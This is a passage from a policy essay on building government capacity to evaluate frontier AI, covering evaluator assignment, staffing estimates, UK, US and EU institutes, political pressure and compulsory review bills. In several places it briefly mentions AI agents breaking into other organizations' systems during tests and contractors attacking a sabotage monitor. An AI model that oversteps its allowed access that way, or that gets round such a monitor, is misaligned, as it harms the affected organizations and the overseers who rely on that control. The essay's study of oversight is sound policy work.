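4. Give evaluators fixed terms that the developer can't end or renew by itself. This relies on reasoning about incentives and on the finding that new auditors make more mistakes.
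5. Pay evaluators through a compulsory levy. Gujarat's central pool is the best precedent, but its effect can't be separated from that of the other changes.

In a mature market, the regulator can take the choice away from developers:

1. Assign evaluators by lot from a licensed pool, with a separate draw for each danger and a fixed fee from the common fund. This has the best experimental support of any measure here, but the experiment involved factories whose pollution anyone with the right equipment could measure again.
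2. Use several years of backchecks when deciding whether to renew a license. By then, the regulator should have enough checked claims to tell careless evaluators from unlucky ones.
3. Introduce capped liability for negligent reviews. The argument is mainly theoretical, and the experience with credit ratings is a warning against setting the cap too high.
4. Rotate whole organizations every few years. The evidence from accounting is mixed, so this should wait until there are enough good replacements.
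5. Require insurance for the harms insurers can afford to pay for. Fire and car insurance are encouraging precedents, but nobody has tried this for frontier AI, and the regulator would still have to order reviews of catastrophic risks.

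## Building the government's own evaluation staff

A regulator that draws evaluators by lot, fixes their fees and rechecks their claims needs employees who understand evaluation. Without them, it can't write good questions for evaluators or recognize poor answers. It doesn't have to run every test itself, and a government that tried to would spend years hiring before it reviewed anything.

### What a government can contract out

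Technical difficulty is a bad guide to which tasks a government should keep in-house. A government can hire a private firm to attack a sabotage monitor, and the firm may be better at it than any ministry. But the government's own staff should judge which attacks matter and whether the firm carried them out properly, because a contractor that hopes to work for developers has a reason to go easy on them.

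| Task | What contractors can do | What government staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting questions | Suggest threats and tests | Choose the questions and decide what counts as a failure |
| Reading full reports | Explain unfamiliar methods | Read every report and pick the claims to check |
| Testing models | Most of the work, within a scope the government wrote | Repeat some tests that support the main conclusion |
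| Backchecking evaluators | Lend specialists with no stake in the first review | Draw the sample and judge the discrepancies |
| Classified tests | Take part if they have security clearance | Hold the secret information and run the tests |
| Deciding | Nothing | Accept the risk, order a fix or block the release |

Reading safety reports takes fewer people than testing, but it determines what the testers look for. An official without technical training might close the file after reading that a fix for the invented monitor was coming, while a trained reviewer would first want to test the fix against harder attacks.

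Classified tests are the hardest to hand over to private evaluators. To judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, a tester needs to know what real attackers can already do and where they get stuck. According to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which covers the UK AI Security Institute's first year of testing, detailed work on these paths to harm often requires highly sensitive information about methods and attackers. State evaluators can use that information, but a private evaluator without it might spend weeks testing a step that attackers mastered long ago.

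Even if the government hires good testers, it may not use their results. In 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models through export controls. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI, the US government's testing center, seems to have tested one of the models only days earlier, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. Instead, officials and business leaders who had influence with the president fought over the outcome. A law could require whoever makes such a decision to respond to the testers' findings in writing.

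### Nine auditing regimes

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in *Public vs Private Bodies* to see when governments do the audits themselves. The regimes cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defense contractors and power grids. All are American except the European one for online platforms.

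One study divided each audit into developing the method, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. It found that public bodies do more of this work when an audit is "critical", which depends on how badly an accident could hurt outsiders, how uncertain the risk is, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Aviation officials are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors.

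Market concentration also matters because a government can do the audits itself if there are only a few large companies to audit, whereas no agency could inspect every model of radio. Stein and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. They assumed six AI companies, two with 25% of the market and four with 12.5%, which gives 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875, higher than their figure of 1,500 for nuclear power.

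From these cases they drew a three-step rule for dividing the work:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If it is critical, a public body or an auditor the government appoints should do it.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them, and how many audits there will be. A large number of routine audits favors private firms.
3. Choose the kind of auditor that fits the first two answers.

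For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests of critical dangers that require sensitive information or access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public supervision could check a company's governance, most of its security, and its scores on standard tests. In the invented case, a private auditor could confirm that staff had run the required monitor tests, and a government team, or specialists it had appointed, could attack the monitor itself.

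The rule depends on how dangerous AI is, which the study does not settle. It scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on factors such as severity, uncertainty and concentration, and averaged the scores. Nuclear cybersecurity scored 2.66, aviation 2.43 and accounting 1.43. Advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7, a little above financial securities, to 2.86, above every other industry. AI agents have since broken into other organizations' systems during tests, which makes the lower end harder to defend.

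Stein and colleagues describe how governments divide the work but don't measure whether the division succeeds, so their study can't show that private auditors would do worse at nuclear plants. They also relied on some crude measures, using the number of Google News results to estimate public concern and the length of technical standards to help estimate uncertainty.

The staffing estimate is even rougher. The researchers counted the government's audit staff in each field and scaled the number to the US AI industry's estimated 2024 size of $25 billion.

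| Field | Government audit staff | Scaled to the AI industry | Technical specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Fewer than 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Accounting | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 | 70–90% |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU could need hundreds of people to audit AI. Their estimate scales staff with industry size, which can produce strange results, such as turning 40 nuclear specialists into as many as 2,000. It would also require more staff whenever AI revenue rose, even if the same companies released the same number of models. They acknowledge that industry size is an imperfect guide to the number of audits.

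In aviation, medicine and several kinds of cybersecurity, public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information, wrote more standardized guidelines, and over time let private auditors do more. A government that contracts out all its AI reviews from the start would miss the chance to learn this way. It could avoid this by sending one or two of its own staff on every private review.

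### Counting the reviewers

A regulator can get a more useful estimate by counting reports. Suppose six developers each submit four full reports a year and each report takes 30 person-weeks to review. Reviewing all 24 reports would take 720 person-weeks. If a reviewer has 40 working weeks a year after holidays and training, the regulator needs 18 reviewers.

This works only if the reports arrive evenly through the year. Rival developers may launch models within days of each other, and four reviews due at once require 120 person-weeks.

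| Time allowed for all four reviews | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 60 |
| 4 weeks | 30 |
| 6 weeks | 20 |
| 8 weeks | 15 |

The 18 permanent reviewers would take nearly seven weeks if they did nothing else. Hiring 60 people for an occasional busy fortnight would be wasteful, so the regulator should stagger the dates for periodic reports and ask developers to give early notice of a release. For the busy periods that remain, Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited outside experts, with contracts agreed in advance so they can start quickly.

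Thirty person-weeks may also be too few. Stein and colleagues assume that some tests could need up to a dozen auditors for a single threat, and a dozen people would use up 30 person-weeks in two and a half weeks. If every report needed 30 person-weeks for each of three threats, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and sabotage, the regulator would need 54 reviewers. With managers, lawyers, engineers and security staff, the total could approach 100.

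Some reports deserve more effort than others. In an early account of its work, the AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing. Light, automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. If the results suggest a worrying increase in ability, staff spend another week or two designing attacks and examining examples by hand. The deepest tier uses outside experts and sometimes studies of human volunteers, and can take several weeks.

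With the same 18 reviewers, a regulator could spend 10 person-weeks on each of 16 reports and 70 on each of the other eight. A light test could miss something a deep one would find, and the institute calls this an open scientific question. The regulator should therefore choose one or two of the eight reports for deep testing at random from those that looked harmless.

Backchecking takes much less staff time than reviewing. The 29 checks in the earlier example took one person 62 working days, so checking six evaluators on that scale would take 372 working days, or about 74 weeks. Two people could do it in a year.

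### Britain, the United States and the EU

The UK has the strongest of the three main government bodies, although nearly all the companies it tests are foreign. The British science and technology department says in its annual report that the AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, and has access agreements with the major frontier developers (DSIT, 2026). The government also wants private evaluators. In May, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the government was developing a wider AI assurance sector as well as its own expertise, according to Westminster Brief.

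The US center is much smaller. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House*.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US center (CAISI, now CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
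|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's total | More than 125 in 2025, many of them not working on frontier safety |
| Money | About £66 million a year; another £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan split over two years | Comes through the European Commission |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal power to demand documents and tests |
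| Power over developers | None directly | None directly | Orders and fines through the Commission |

The £66 million comes from Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, and the additional £120 million from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Associated Press puts the UK institute's budget at about eight times the US center's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times, mainly because Transformer counts half of the loan in the US budget. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and six times $15 million is $90 million, so the two roughly agree on what Britain spends.

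The UK institute's larger budget seems to produce more findings. Transformer noted that the safety reports on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American center. This is weak evidence about the skill of the center's staff, who include Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, because the center may have found problems that the developers didn't mention.

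Neither institute can compel a developer to give it access, so both depend on invitations, much as METR does. The EU has the strongest legal powers, but it could struggle to use them if too few of its staff can test a frontier model. The Commission can appoint outside experts for an evaluation, but it still needs employees who can choose them and check their work.

### Hiring reviewers and handling conflicts

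Pay is the most obvious obstacle. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a House hearing in July that people who can test these models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Among the skilled jobs in Stein and colleagues' study, deep-learning engineers had the highest average salary, at $150,000 to $182,000. A government that can't match a frontier developer's pay can still narrow the gap with a separate pay scale for technical staff. It can also offer work that few other employers can, such as tests based on secret intelligence.

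Kratsios wants to recruit people for "tours of duty", in which they spend a few years in government and then return to industry. This would attract people who don't want a civil service career, but it would also raise the number of staff needed. If reviewers stay for two years and spend their first 13 working weeks on training and security checks, each provides 67 weeks of reviewing instead of 80, so the regulator needs 22 people to do the work of 18.

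Short tours also create conflicts of interest with former and future employers. A ban on anyone who has worked for a developer would remove some of those conflicts but also exclude much of the expertise. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Collin Burns as director of the US center in April after realizing he had worked for Anthropic.

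Cooling-off periods like those for private evaluators would be less disruptive. If 18 reviewers came in equal numbers from six developers, keeping them out of their former employers' cases would still leave 15 for each review. The director is harder to replace on a single case, so a deputy with no link to the director's former employer should make the decisions about that company.

Secondments can fill gaps in knowledge. Universities could lend biologists, and intelligence agencies could lend people who understand hostile states. According to Transformer, the UK institute's new interim director in 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. Stein and colleagues suggest that an evaluation team could even include senior people from the developer. They could help explain how a system works, but they shouldn't choose the tests or vote on the result.

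### Money, computing power and secure rooms

Salaries are a small expense compared with the harm a review is meant to prevent. If each employee costs $300,000 a year including overheads, a staff of 60 costs $18 million a year. That is nearly twice the US center's annual appropriation, but six developers could cover it by paying only $3 million each.

Stein and colleagues recommend funding public evaluators through both taxes and industry fees. A compulsory levy, like the one for private evaluators, would protect the budget from some political cuts if the law fixed the levy for several years. Some tax funding would still help, because an agency funded entirely by fees might hesitate to recommend measures that could put a developer out of business.

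Computing power is another large expense. METR's investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth. If each of 24 reviews used as much, the total would be $9.6 million, almost the US center's whole appropriation. Private companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, as Hatheway points out, so governments will be tempted to accept free access to it.

The UK has already accepted such help for a different project. HM Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic will supply a new biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in model credits, up to twice the £100 million of public money for the laboratory. That may suit a research laboratory, which doesn't have to judge the two companies, but an evaluator with the same arrangement would have to worry about losing most of its resources after a harsh report. An evaluator should pay for its access to models or have a legal right to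 it.

DSIT reports that the UK launched a public supercomputer, Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, and Transformer notes that the US Department of Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Public supercomputers are of limited help, though, because a government can't run a closed model on its own machines unless the developer hands over the weights. Keeping several companies' weights in one building would also create an obvious target for thieves. Testing on the developer's machines avoids the extra copy, but the developer must then be unable to log the government's test questions.

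The government still needs its own secure rooms for classified questions, full reports and test results. Stein and colleagues recommend security clearances for people who test the internals of highly capable models, and precautions to keep test questions out of training data. The rooms also need isolated networks, because a model under test can cause real damage. If a test at the government's laboratory led to a break-in like those by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, the laboratory should have to report it on the same terms as a developer.

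### How a government loses its evaluators

A government can lose this capacity much faster than it can build it. According to Transformer, the White House removed Burns four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later, and the head of the center's parent institute took over temporarily. In May, the Commerce Department deleted a web page about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models.

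Congress also gave the center $10 million a year for three fiscal years in a row, while the models it was supposed to test became far more capable. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million. His separate bill to establish the center permanently in law would provide $20 million a year, according to FedScoop. He proposed raising that to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying that no one could yet know exactly what the center would need.

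A statute would make the center harder to abolish but would not keep people from ignoring it. It would help more to give the director a fixed term and require the president to explain any dismissal to Congress. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center out of the Commerce Department, whose mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. Moving it to the Energy Department would bring it closer to secure facilities and computing power, but would also disrupt a small team that has already lost people.

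### Political pressure and secrecy

In November, the Associated Press, relying on two unnamed former officials, reported that officials had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think the arrangement could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, because an agency closer to the president can get quicker action on a dangerous finding, but the White House can also more easily tell it to drop the finding.

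Political pressure could make a review too harsh as well as too lenient. Transformer reports that people attributed Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, and the same administration later restricted Anthropic's models. This doesn't prove that the restriction was a punishment, but published criteria and a published summary of the test results would have helped outsiders judge whether it was.

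In June, President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models, in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Officials kept the resulting framework unpublished in August but planned a public event to promote it, Semafor reported. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

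The order says it doesn't authorize compulsory licensing. But Thierer's complaint has some merit, because the government had already restricted two of Anthropic's models and delayed one of OpenAI's. A company that knows this may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. It also can't plan a release around the review if it doesn't know what counts as a bad result or what would happen after one.

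An AI agency can reasonably keep secret its test questions and any weakness an attacker could use, but it has no similar reason to hide which models qualify, how long a review lasts, who decides, or how a company can appeal. The Associated Press contrasts AI with cars, which the government crashes into walls, sharing the data with the public. An AI agency could at least publish which models it tested, when, and whether it finished.

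The government's evaluators also need oversight. An auditor with security clearance that answers to the legislature, such as the US Government Accountability Office, could read a sample of complete files every year and compare the technical staff's conclusions with the final decisions. Officials who overruled the staff would have to sign a written explanation. The British and American institutes have already agreed to share research and testing, so each could also repeat some of the other's tests, which would make it harder for either government to suppress a finding that both had reached separately.

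### The case for compulsory government review

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants to require government review of powerful models before their release. On November 10, he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to each covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and release plans. They would have to do so again before releasing a substantially modified version.

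The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing can't replace national security oversight, and that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do the government's job. He said the bill "isn’t about stopping AI or stifling innovation," as quoted in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. A compulsory review would cover a company that refuses every voluntary one, and that company may need review the most. It would also happen before release, while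 the European system allows a model onto the market first.

His point about capacity also applies to the government, which is short of evaluators too. Clearances are a better argument, but the government could give them to outsiders. Private evaluators can't supply the authority to stop a release, but the bill would provide it.

The staffing example shows how the deadline could defeat the bill's purpose. Four models submitted on the same day would require 120 person-weeks of review. A team of 18 would need about 47 days, so it would miss the 30-day deadline and meet the 60-day one only if it had no other work. Finishing in 30 days would take 28 reviewers. A developer could therefore gain from submitting its model when the agency was busiest. The law could let the agency keep a model off the market past the deadline if an early test had found a specific danger, subject to quick court review.

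Developers can fairly object that a two-month delay is long for this industry, and that a series of "substantial" modifications could put the same model through several reviews a year. Delay can also harm the public if the new version fixes a security flaw. An exemption for urgent repairs would prevent that harm, though someone would have to check that each repair didn't also make the model more capable.

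The NSA has cleared staff, secure buildings and long experience of cyberattacks, but choosing it raises a different problem. As an intelligence agency, it might prefer to keep a weakness secret and use it rather than have the developer fix it. In May, Hatheway criticized an earlier White House idea that could have put the NSA and other security officials in charge of reviews. She argued that a review staffed by the intelligence community and influenced by the industry would be no better than relying on the judgment of a few chief executives, and that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. Gottheimer's bill would attach consequences to the review, but it doesn't address her objection to who would staff and influence it.

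The bill would also leave gaps. It focuses on release, so the NSA might never see a model that a company used only internally. The NSA could also miss the weakness in the hypothetical sabotage monitor, because that weakness has nothing to do with helping a customer make a weapon. Private evaluators would still have to examine such dangers.

Other lawmakers have considered similar powers. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies. It would also override state AI laws. Gottheimer's bill hadn't passed by early December, so he would have to reintroduce it in January.

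Compulsory review is easiest to justify for biological weapons and major cyberattacks, where secret information improves the tests and a release may be impossible to reverse. A civilian agency could lead the review and borrow specialists from the NSA, which would reduce the NSA's conflict of interest while still drawing on its knowledge. Congress would have to fund the reviewers before the deadlines took effect, because an understaffed agency would either hold up harmless models or let dangerous ones through when its time ran out.
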